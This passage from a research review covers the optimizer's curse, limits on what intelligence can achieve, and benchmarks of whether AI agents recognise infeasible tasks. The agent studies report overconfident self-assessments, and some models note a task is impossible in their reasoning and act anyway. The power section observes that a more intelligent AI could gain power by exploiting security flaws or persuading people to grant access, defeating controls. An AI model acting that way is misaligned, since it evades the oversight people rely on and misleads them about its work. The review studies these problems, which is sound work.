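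Suppose g is 0.50 and c is 0.05, as before, and an agent has thought of several plans, each with a true 0.06 chance of success. None is worth attempting, because the threshold is 0.10. The agent's estimates of these chances are unbiased, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 0.03.

| Plans considered | Average estimate for the best-looking plan | Chance that at least one plan appears to pass the threshold |
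|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.060 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.085 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.106 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.135 | Over 99.9% |

Suppose all the plans an agent might consider would leave it worse off. If it considers only one, it will usually be right to do nothing and will do nothing. If it considers 100, at least one will almost certainly seem worth trying. An agent that considers more options therefore needs better calibration. An agent considering 100 bad plans would need errors about a third as large as those of an agent considering three to keep the best-looking plan below the threshold for acting, on average.

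Even the agent with one plan has a milder version of the problem. In the 9% of cases where it goes ahead, its estimate averages about 0.114, nearly double the true value. According to *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks 2013), the most general form of the effect is that when an agent accepts an uncertain prospect because its estimate passes a positive threshold, it tends to have overvalued the prospect. The agent here applies such a threshold when it compares p with c/g.

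The effect can also change which plan ranks highest, if some estimates are less reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is correctly labelled as holding 50 coins. The other nine each hold 45, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest reads 60. Someone who takes the box marked 60 gets 45 coins instead of 50. Speculative plans have the same advantage over familiar ones, because their value can be overestimated by more.

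People don't seem to allow for this by themselves. *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes an experiment in which Daniel Feiler and two colleagues showed people listings for recently sold houses, asked which had sold for the most, and then asked how much that house had sold for. The guesses were significantly too high.

### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is for the agent to combine each estimate with what it already knew about options of that sort, using Bayes' rule, and to choose only afterwards. If true values and errors both follow normal distributions, this takes one line:

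corrected estimate = m + α × (estimate − m), where α = t²/(t² + s²)

Here m is the average true value of such options, t is the standard deviation of their true values, and s is the standard deviation of the errors. A less reliable estimate makes α smaller, which moves the corrected figure closer to m.

Suppose plans of a certain kind have an average success chance of 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the agent's estimation errors also have a standard deviation of 0.03. Then α is 0.5, and an estimate of 0.13 should be lowered to 0.095, just below the threshold of 0.1. The agent should go ahead only if its original estimate is above 0.14. If its errors were twice as large, the estimate would have to be above 0.26. Rasmusen similarly advises managers, without using the formula, to reject any innovation that doesn't look substantially better than carrying on as before.

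If the agent's prior beliefs are right, picking the plan with the highest corrected estimate introduces no further bias, because plans with a corrected estimate of, say, 0.09 have an average true chance of 0.09. This answers one reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, who objects that correcting the estimates only produces a new batch from which the agent will again pick the highest.

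But the agent needs a source for its prior, as Ben-Haim points out, and a bad prior can make its estimates worse. If the agent in the last example believed that such plans had an average success chance of 0.20, it would adjust an accurate estimate of 0.06 up to 0.13 and go ahead. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), on the analysis of experiments, finds that a well-motivated prior is often enough to remove the bias, and so treats checking the prior as vital. An agent can check its prior against its record when the task is familiar, but it has little to check against when the task is new, which is also when its estimates are likely to be worst.

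Smith and Winkler note that errors shared by all the estimates make the curse smaller, because an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't help any one plan stand out. An agent that applied the full correction anyway would be too cautious. But an agent that overrates its own skill will overestimate every plan that relies on that skill, whether it considers one plan or a hundred. A's mistake is closer to this, since she had only one plan and her estimate was far too high before any selection took place.

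Greater intelligence could make the curse better or worse. A commenter on the same essay expects it to be about as serious for a superintelligence, arguing that the world will always be more complicated than any model of it and that no mind can fully model itself. A more intelligent agent would presumably think of more plans and also judge each one more accurately. The gain in accuracy may outweigh the effect of having more plans, because the overestimate grows slowly with their number. Going from ten plans to 100 raises it from 1.54s to 2.51s, which the agent can offset by cutting its errors by about 40%. Even with a million plans, it would be just under 5s. But an agent that got better at thinking of plans much faster than it got better at judging them would still get worse at telling which ones will work.

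Such an agent can also re-estimate the plan it has picked, which requires no prior. If the new estimate is unbiased and its error is independent of the old one, the luck that put the plan on top doesn't affect the new estimate. In the example with ten bad plans, the winner's estimate averages 0.106 the first time and 0.06 the second. This works only if the agent is willing to drop the plan and doesn't keep re-checking plans down the list until one passes by chance.

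## How far intelligence determines what can be achieved

Accurate estimates help an agent choose among its plans, but they don't supply missing resources, such as penicillin on a ship that carries none. An agent can also use its intelligence to find a better method, which raises its actual chance of success. How much the chance can rise depends on what the plan needs besides thought.

### What intelligence supplies and what it works with

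A cleverer ship's doctor with no penicillin might think of a better plan, such as radioing other ships. She might find a new way to nurse the patient so that he breathes more easily, or persuade a reluctant captain to change course. She might also make a better tool, such as a mask that delivers oxygen from the welding cylinders in the engine room. Each of these would improve the patient's chances and require only what is already on board.

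But all these plans depend on something she can't supply by thinking. The mask is useless if the cylinders are empty, and the radio helps only if a ship within range has the drug and its captain agrees to help. If the patient has one day to live, a plan that takes two days won't save him. Without a test, she may have no way to find out whether bacteria or a virus caused the pneumonia. An agent needs matter, energy, time, data, access and often other people's consent, and the laws of physics limit what it can do with these resources.

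Some of these limits are firmer than others. The ship can't go faster than its engines allow, but the doctor might get the coastguard to send a helicopter. If the ship is out of range of any helicopter, another ship could meet it halfway. Intelligence often makes up for a missing input by finding another route to the same end, so people can easily mistake an unworkable plan for an unreachable goal. Showing that a goal is infeasible requires ruling out every route to it. Conservation of energy rules out every design for a perpetual motion machine, but few obstacles to everyday aims are so general.

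### Forecasting chaotic systems

For one kind of limit it is possible to calculate how much extra ability helps. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting state grows roughly exponentially for as long as it stays small. An initial error of δ becomes about δ × e^(t/τ) after a time t, where τ is the growth time, the time an error takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.72). A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives

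useful forecast time ≈ τ × ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose the captain wants to know where a storm is going. Errors in its position have a growth time of two days, and he can tolerate an error of 100 km. If he knows its present position to within 1 km, his forecast is useful for 2 × ln 100, or about 9.2 days. Each tenfold gain in precision adds ln 10, or about 2.3, growth times, which is 4.6 days here.

| Error in the storm's present position | Useful forecast time |
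|---|---|
| 1 km | 9.2 days |
| 100 m | 13.8 days |
| 1 m | 23.0 days |
| 1 mm | 36.8 days |
| The width of an atom | 69 days |

Forecasting the storm's position a year ahead would require knowing its present position to within about 10⁻⁷⁴ metres, which is far smaller than an atom (about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across).

A more intelligent forecaster could design better instruments and a better model of how storms move. Both would help, since a flawed model adds errors of its own, but the forecast range grows only logarithmically with accuracy, so further improvements would soon add little. The real atmosphere is probably even harder to predict than this formula implies, because errors on small scales grow faster than errors on large ones. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, similarly expects even an incredibly powerful AI to predict the motion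 of three bodies orbiting one another only marginally further ahead than people and computers can now, at least in the general case.

But an agent can often manage something without predicting it far ahead. The captain needs only a day or two of warning to steer around the storm. If an agent can act on the system itself, it can also correct errors before they grow large. Suppose the agent measures the system every half a growth time and each time brings it back to within δ of where it should be. The error then never exceeds δ × e^0.5, or about 1.65δ, however long this goes on. The physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in 1990 that small, well-timed adjustments can hold some chaotic systems close to a regular cycle. The sensitivity that ruins long forecasts is useful here because it lets a slight push have a large effect later.

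Control of this kind requires frequent measurements, a quick response and a way to influence the system, and the captain has no way to influence a storm. Chaos mainly rules out plans that depend on a detailed prediction made long in advance, such as timing a voyage six months ahead to fit between two particular storms. A capable captain wouldn't try that, but he could still look up how often storms cross his route in each month and choose his season and ship accordingly, because such averages are much easier to predict than single events.

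### The dispute over returns to intelligence

People who agree about physics and chaos still disagree about how much a more intelligent agent could achieve. Bostrom thinks superintelligent agents "could be extremely powerful". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he argues that one ability can produce others, so an AI good at improving its own reasoning could use that skill to become good at strategy, persuasion or hacking. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate how much a better mind could learn from very little data. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), a civilisation of geniuses receives a few images from another universe, years apart, and works out much of that universe's physics from them.

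The geniuses succeed partly because the images Yudkowsky gave them contain enough clues. If two theories predict the same result for every experiment done so far, thinking about those results can't reveal which theory is true. It might suggest that one is simpler, or suggest an experiment that would distinguish them, but somebody would still have to do the experiment. Amodei thinks particle physicists are in roughly this position. They have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligence would help them drastically, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

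He generalises this into a question about "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. The idea comes from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a project that is waiting for data may gain little from more intelligence. Amodei lists five things that can become the scarce input once intelligence is plentiful:

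- The speed of the outside world: cells grow and chemical reactions run at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data, as in particle physics.
- Intrinsic complexity, which includes chaos.
- Constraints from humans, such as laws, clinical trial rules and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

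Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time, because intelligent agents can work on the bottleneck itself. They might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals, or help speed up clinical trials. Only the physical laws are absolute. He also thinks returns to intelligence are already high in parts of biology. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year, usually of a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress, and a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His evidence is that the same few people often make several of them, and that many could have come sooner. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general.

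This evidence is suggestive, but Amodei chose his examples from discoveries that worked, and he mentions that some were delayed for years because other scientists wouldn't support them. More intelligence would not necessarily have shortened that part of the delay. Critics on the other side question whether anyone can be confident that a bottleneck has no way around it, since AI systems might put far more thought into the problem than people ever have.

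François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, suspects that intelligence has an upper limit. In a passage quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, he describes intelligence as a conversion ratio and compares improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because little improvement is left once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. Chollet accepts that people have not reached the limit, and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory. His view therefore allows for machines that achieve far more than people do, even if intelligence is limited.

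Some of the disagreement is about access to the outside world. The 2026 essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* claims that a datacentre of geniuses, largely cut off from the rest of the economy, would not work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease. Amodei also imagines geniuses in a datacentre, but he assumes that they can use the internet, order materials and direct people and laboratory equipment. He could accept that the isolated geniuses would fail and still expect his own to succeed. Someone who expected the isolated geniuses to succeed would have to argue that they could get what they needed from the data they started with, which is closer to Yudkowsky's story.

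The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that discussions of AI's effects should focus on power, the ability to modify one's environment, instead of intelligence. People have gained power mostly by using tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another tool, so they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it. A highly capable system might have little power if people limited what it could do. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the essay, they also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

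The distinction between intelligence and power is useful, but the comparison with people using AI is weaker. It depends on a person adding something to the system or at least being able to direct it, and this may stop being true. In chess, a strong player working with an engine could once beat an engine alone, but the best engines now gain little from human advice. The comparison is also less reassuring when an AI acts against people's wishes, because those people may not have an equally good AI helping them. An agent can use its intelligence to get power, by finding a security flaw or persuading someone to grant it access, so controls that work on one system may fail on a more intelligent one.

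In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor defend their framework and reject the idea of a sudden takeoff. The blogger oliviahelens replied in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that gradual effects would not make the technology normal. Both could be right about the pace, but a bottleneck that delays a change by twenty years doesn't determine how large the change will be.

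Returns to intelligence would matter most in a takeoff, because an AI that improved AI research would in turn be improved by that research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyses how fast this loop could run and concludes that a system's ability can't grow to infinity by a particular date unless the time each round of improvement takes quickly falls towards zero. If each round takes at least a month, because a model has to be trained or chips built, there are at most twelve rounds in a year, and twelve finite improvements produce a finite improvement. Growth could still be faster than exponential. If rounds took a month each and the first doubled the system's ability, the second multiplied it by four, the third by eight, and so on, the system would be 64 times as able after three months and over a thousand times as able after four.

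In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) examine how AI might pass from human level to a level beyond that of large human organisations. They don't rule out that progress will keep accelerating, but they are certain that even such a system would not be omnipotent. They say nobody can take for granted that it would cure ageing, upload human brains or build structures that capture most of a star's energy.

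### When one input becomes plentiful

Software development gives some evidence about what happens when AI makes one step of a job much easier. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did afterwards. The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task alone. Adopting all three had a large combined effect on writing code and a much smaller one on finishing it.

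| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The figure for commits is the 180% rise that press coverage of the study leads with, and releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model, suppose that code x and human effort h matter equally, and that

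output = ((x⁻³ + h⁻³)/2)^(−1/3)

An elasticity of 0.25 implies an exponent of −3. If x and h both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21. Unlimited code raises it only to 1.26, because human effort hasn't changed.

The gain was even smaller when measured by use. Demirer and colleagues also tracked new applications in four online marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new applications grew in most of them, but the total use of new applications in their first three months didn't increase in any. Either many of the extra applications are poor, or people take time to find the good ones, and the data can't show which.

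These results fit Amodei's picture of an air force short of planes, but they don't show that intelligence has low returns in software. The scarce input was human review, and a better model might need less of it or do some of it. Demirer and colleagues say this could loosen the constraint. Releases are also a rough measure of achievement, since a developer could use the extra code to improve the next release instead of releasing more often. The study didn't measure quality directly, and it left out most of the software that companies write for their own use. It was also observational, so its results depend on whether matching removed other differences between adopters and non-adopters. Demirer and colleagues did check that the two groups were on similar trends before adoption, and that adopting coding tools without AI didn't produce the same effects.

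### Problems that need little except thought

Mathematics needs hardly anything on Amodei's list. A proof requires no laboratory and nobody's permission, although a machine still needs computing time to find one. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, picked the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had one attempt at each, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

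A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, at a cost of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different setups, and it solved three more, for a total of five at a cost of over $220,000 in computing. Their 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed.

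The budget in the main test was looser than the researchers intended. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, which turned out to be about twice what they had assumed, so the attempts that hit the limit had spent between $545 and $572. The researchers therefore counted only solutions that cost $300 or less at the true prices, which excluded a third solution that had cost $405.

The model's ability clearly made a difference, since the older models had the same assumed budget and solved nothing. Money seems to have mattered too, because four of Astra's solutions across all the attempts cost more than $300. But the extra attempts varied the budget, the setup and the number of tries together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The results also provide little evidence about aims that depend on experiments or on other people.

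A failure also doesn't show that a problem was beyond the model's intelligence. The model may have found the right argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that when an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in May 2026, the proof was 18 pages long but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. Most of the extra length came from one deep result that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. Other attempts also soon did better. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's tracking page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a batch of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

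Some of the 68 conjectures might be impossible to solve under the test's rules. A statement can be independent of a set of axioms, meaning that it can be neither proved nor disproved from them. Nobody knows whether any of the conjectures is independent of Lean's standard axioms. If one is, no increase in intelligence or budget would produce a solution that Lean accepts from those axioms.

### Mistaken verdicts of infeasibility

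One of Astra's five solutions disproved a conjecture by Erdős about sets of n positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, which has a smaller largest member. Erdős asked how small the largest member, N, can be. Powers of two give an N of half of 2ⁿ, and the best earlier construction gave about 22% of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that N could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The problem dates from 1931, when he was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious one.

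Astra proved him wrong by showing that, for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest member, N, is below that fraction of 2ⁿ. But N still can't be much smaller than 2ⁿ/n. A set with n members has 2ⁿ subsets, counting the empty one, and their totals all lie between 0 and n × N. If the totals are all different, n × N + 1 must be at least 2ⁿ. Erdős and Leo Moser later raised this lower limit to a constant times 2ⁿ/√n. As a fraction of 2ⁿ, that limit approaches zero as n grows, so it is consistent with Astra's sets.

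The disproof passed a Lean checker built to withstand deliberate attempts to fool it, and Adamczewski and Bloom are confident that it is correct. Astra found it in two of four attempts, apparently by the same argument. But when Adamczewski and Bloom wrote, mathematicians had not yet "digested" the disproof, and human experts had not yet produced the usual paper. The proof also doesn't establish how large a set has to be before it beats a given fraction. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on ten earlier results from the same model, none of which had been peer reviewed. It notes that even with a Lean certificate, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the answer matters.

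In July 2026, a mathematician who saw an AI searching for these sets could reasonably have called the search a waste of computing time. Her evidence would have been Erdős's opinion and 95 years without a counterexample, but a more capable agent could still find one. If the AI had been trying to square the circle, she could have cited Lindemann's proof that this is impossible, which holds however capable the agent is.

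## How well AI models recognise what they cannot do

Agents rarely have proof that an aim is impossible, so they usually have to judge whether they can achieve it. Researchers have tested how well AI systems make this judgement, both in simple games and when language models write software and operate computers.

### Keys and chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that kept pursuing a sub-goal after it had stopped being useful. The researchers trained the agent with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. The agent moved through mazes containing keys and chests. It earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. The researchers then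 put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The detours lowered its score because later rewards counted for less.

The surplus keys were useless, but the agent could reach them. In the terms of the three doctors' decision, p, the chance of getting a key, was high, and the agent acted as if g, what a key would add, were still high. Only one of the agent's aims in the experiment was infeasible. It occasionally spent the rest of a game trying to collect the keys it already held, which the game shows in the top right corner of the screen, while chests were still unopened.

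Training had given the agent little reason to tell keys and chests apart. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a 2025 paper that uses a later version of the game, explains why. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake collects them a little too early but still opens chests, so it scores almost as well as one that wants only chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours to collect keys.

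Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments. He argues that a model trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge is unlikely to make the key collector's mistake, and that any current language model can explain why it is a mistake. When he suggested hoarding keys to GPT-4o, it replied that this would be counterproductive.

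There is good evidence that varying the training levels helps. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this error. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from a replication, in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

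But not all variety in training helps. The original coin levels differed in layout and obstacles, but those differences did not separate "reach the coin" from "reach the end". In a third game, the researchers always put a piece of cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and the agent learned to go to that corner. It kept using the corner as a guide until they scattered the cheese over quite a large area. So Thorstad's prediction depends on whether training includes situations in which the right aim and the wrong one lead to different results. For an infeasible aim, that means situations in which the agent tries and fails.

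### Planning towards unreachable states

Some agents plan using a generator, a part of the program that proposes future situations, and another part that chooses one to aim for. A generator that can propose situations it has never met will also propose some that can't happen. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studied this in a game where an agent crosses fields of lava to find a sword and a shield, then uses them to defeat a monster. The game ends if the agent steps in lava or meets the monster without both items. Once the agent picks up an item, it can't put it down.

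Some of the targets that the generator proposed were impossible to reach from any situation, such as a map with no agent on it. Others were possible at the start of the game but not later. For example, an agent holding both the sword and the shield might plan a route through a situation in which it holds neither, even though it can no longer get back to one.

For one of the planners that Zhao and colleagues tested, about 3% of the generator's targets were impossible from anywhere and about 5% were impossible from the agent's current situation. These small shares add up over a plan with several steps. If 8% of sub-goals were unreachable, independently of one another, about 34% of chains of five sub-goals would contain at least one. The real figure could be higher because a planner that searches for the shortest chain will tend to favour impossible shortcuts, another instance of the optimizer's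 curse.

The way an agent practises may keep it from learning to avoid impossible targets. In a common training method, the program takes a situation the agent reached later in a run and trains the agent as if that had been its target all along. This gets a lot of practice out of each run, but every example has a target the agent reached. An agent trained only in this way has no examples of impossible targets, so its estimates for them may be badly wrong. Zhao and colleagues warn that more training of the same sort won't solve this.

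Their remedy is a separate evaluator, which watches the agent play and learns how many steps each target takes to reach. Write D(s, g) for the number of steps from situation s to target g. Each time the agent moves from s to a new situation s′, the evaluator updates its estimate:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ satisfies the target, and infinite if the game ends there without the agent reaching it. For a target that is always three steps away, the estimate settles at 3. For an unreachable target, no state ever has a distance of 0, so repeated updates push the estimate towards infinity. In practice, the evaluator learns a probability for each number of steps from 1 to 15, and one for anything longer. Adding up the first few probabilities gives the chance of reaching the target within that many steps, and the agent can reject the target if this chance is close to zero.

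The evaluator also needs training on targets that the agent cannot reach. Half of its training targets come from the same run, a quarter come from other runs of the same task, and the generator produces the remaining quarter. The targets from other runs include situations such as holding only the shield, which an agent that picked up the sword first can never reach. The generator's targets include situations that never occur in any run.

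Zhao and colleagues added the evaluator to three existing kinds of planning agent. Two of these choose sub-goals as they play, and with the evaluator they misjudged unreachable targets less, aimed for them less often, and did better in new mazes, including ones with more lava than they had trained on. The third kind learns from imagined next moves, and it performed better when the evaluator removed the impossible ones. The tests used small grid worlds in which the researchers could calculate exactly which situations were reachable, so the results don't show that the method would work for a vaguer aim such as curing a disease. The original failure has a more general cause, which is that any agent that learns mainly from its successes will have few examples of what it can't do.

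### Whether language models can predict their own success

Researchers can ask a language model directly how likely it is to succeed at a task. Good estimates are higher for the tasks it can do than for those it cannot, and they match how often it succeeds. Suppose a model can do half of a set of tasks, and it estimates its chance of success at 0.9 for those and 0.8 for the rest. It separates the two groups perfectly but is badly overconfident, and if it attempts every task it rates at 0.5 or higher, it will attempt them all. Someone who knew this pattern could correct for it by raising the threshold to 0.85. A second model with the same abilities that estimates 0.5 for every task is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help it choose between tasks, and changing the threshold wouldn't fix that.

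The usual measure of discrimination, the ability to separate tasks a model can do from tasks it can't, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen task the model can do got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen task it can't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Barkan and colleagues measured both properties in models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. In their first experiment, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, although most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed better at telling which tasks they would solve, though most Claude models were still worse at this than several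 Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

In the second experiment, each model received nine offers of work in a row. A completed task earned a dollar and a failed one cost a dollar, so an offer was worth accepting if the chance of success was above 0.5. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could do about half of them, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures, and by the fifth offer it was accepting only about half. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many as before and made roughly no profit. Sonnet 3.5 earned more mainly because it became more cautious. It got no better at telling which tasks it could do, and its estimates of its chance of success remained too high.

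In a third experiment by Barkan and colleagues, ten models worked on longer software tasks and re-estimated their chances of success after each step. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident, although the researchers had expected models to judge their chances better once they had started work. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

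Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested newer models on 100 harder software tasks. One copy of a model did the task, and another copy estimated the chance of success before the work began, partway through, or after seeing the finished code.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate after seeing the code | AUROC before the work | AUROC after seeing the code |
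|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were far too confident. Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro put its chance of success at 99% on average, so its estimates could hardly have separated easy tasks from hopeless ones. Seeing the finished code seems to have made the models slightly worse at telling successes from failures, perhaps because wrong code can look plausible. But with only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance.

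The models became less confident partway through. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% when a quarter of the work was done to 17% when three-quarters was done, which was below its actual success rate. The drop was of little use in predicting failure, because estimates fell slightly more for attempts that succeeded than for attempts that failed. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, Sonnet models had grown more confident, but they were judging their own work as they did it, and the tasks were easier.

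Kaddour and colleagues also told the estimating copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate. This reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell by about the same amount whether the code was right or wrong, so the model became better calibrated but no better at picking out the failures. For the other two models, the estimates fell further when the code was wrong, though again the sample was too small to be sure.

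Much larger models do seem to overestimate themselves less. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares small and large models on tasks done by typing commands into a computer terminal. On the easier of two sets of tasks, GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points. Two models with about 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On the harder set, all the models lowered their estimates, but their success rates fell by more. Agents like these are most overconfident on the hardest tasks, which are also the most likely to be infeasible.

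Training can improve these estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its stated confidence matches the task's outcome. After this training, a small model's early estimates helped identify likely failures on simulated household tasks described in text, and the model completed as many tasks as before. It learned which tasks it tended to fail, but could not predict which attempts at a given task would fail. Results on a simulated shopping site were inconclusive because the model rarely succeeded there. In the same way, the ship's doctor might learn that searches for medicine usually fail but be unable to tell that today's search is failing.

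### Tasks that cannot be done as specified

An agent that keeps working after being given an impossible task may not have noticed that the task is impossible, may have noticed and carried on anyway, or may have switched to something it can do. In tests of agents that operate computers, "impossible" usually means impossible in the way the user asked. The feasibility check in *CURA* (2026), for example, does not count workarounds as success, because an agent with internet access and programming tools could find one for most tasks.

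In *OSWorld* (2024), an early set of tests for agents that operate computers, about 8% of the tasks are impossible because they rely on features the software doesn't have. GPT-4V correctly gave up on 16.67% of these and completed 13.34% of the feasible tasks. Some other agents gave up so readily that they got credit on impossible tasks without recognising that they were impossible. A test of whether agents recognise impossible tasks therefore has to include feasible ones as well.

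*Just Do It!?* (2025) describes an agent that seems not to have noticed that its task was impossible. A user asked Claude Sonnet 4 to find a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago, although YouTube has existed only since 2005. The agent sorted the videos by date and scrolled endlessly. It presumably knew when YouTube was founded, and a person who remembered this would not have opened the site.

Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, tested this on a larger scale. They altered ordinary instructions for operating an app so that they no longer made sense. Some contradicted themselves, such as an instruction to save a file by pressing "delete". Others didn't fit the screen, such as an instruction to press the red button when all the buttons were blue. The right response was to stop. The table shows how often four models responded correctly, without and then with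 an added instruction to check whether the request was feasible.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Self-contradictory instructions | Instructions that don't fit the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76%, then 76% | 4%, then 51% | 1%, then 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70%, then 67% | 31%, then 59% | 12%, then 42% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75%, then 73% | 10%, then 35% | 7%, then 28% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77%, then 77% | 9%, then 47% | 7%, then 37% |

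Without the reminder, the larger Qwen model did no better than the smaller one, and GPT-5 did worse than both. The reminder helped the more capable models more. GPT-5 could evidently recognise many of these problems but usually didn't look for them unless reminded. Each test covered only one screen and one action, so an agent that would have stopped one step later still failed.

Sometimes the model mentioned the problem in its reasoning and then pressed the button anyway. This counts against Thorstad's argument that a model which can explain a mistake is unlikely to make it. Huang and colleagues reduced such cases by adding a signal to the model's internal activity that pushed it towards stopping. They added it when the activity resembled the pattern that impossible instructions had produced in earlier examples. Together with the reminder, this raised Qwen3-VL-32B's scores on the two kinds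 of impossible instruction to 84% and 71%, and lowered its score on ordinary instructions by only one point. The pattern must have distinguished possible from impossible instructions fairly well, even though the model had not been acting on the difference.

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made tasks impossible by removing tools. They had three strong models complete a set of tasks, noted which tools every successful attempt had used, and removed those. Two people checked 283 of the 1,036 altered tasks and judged about 95% of these to be impossible. The researchers then told nine models to decide whether each task was possible before starting, and to stop if it wasn't.

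| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Infeasible tasks on which the model wrongly continued |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.2% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 58.4% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.0% | 57.8% |
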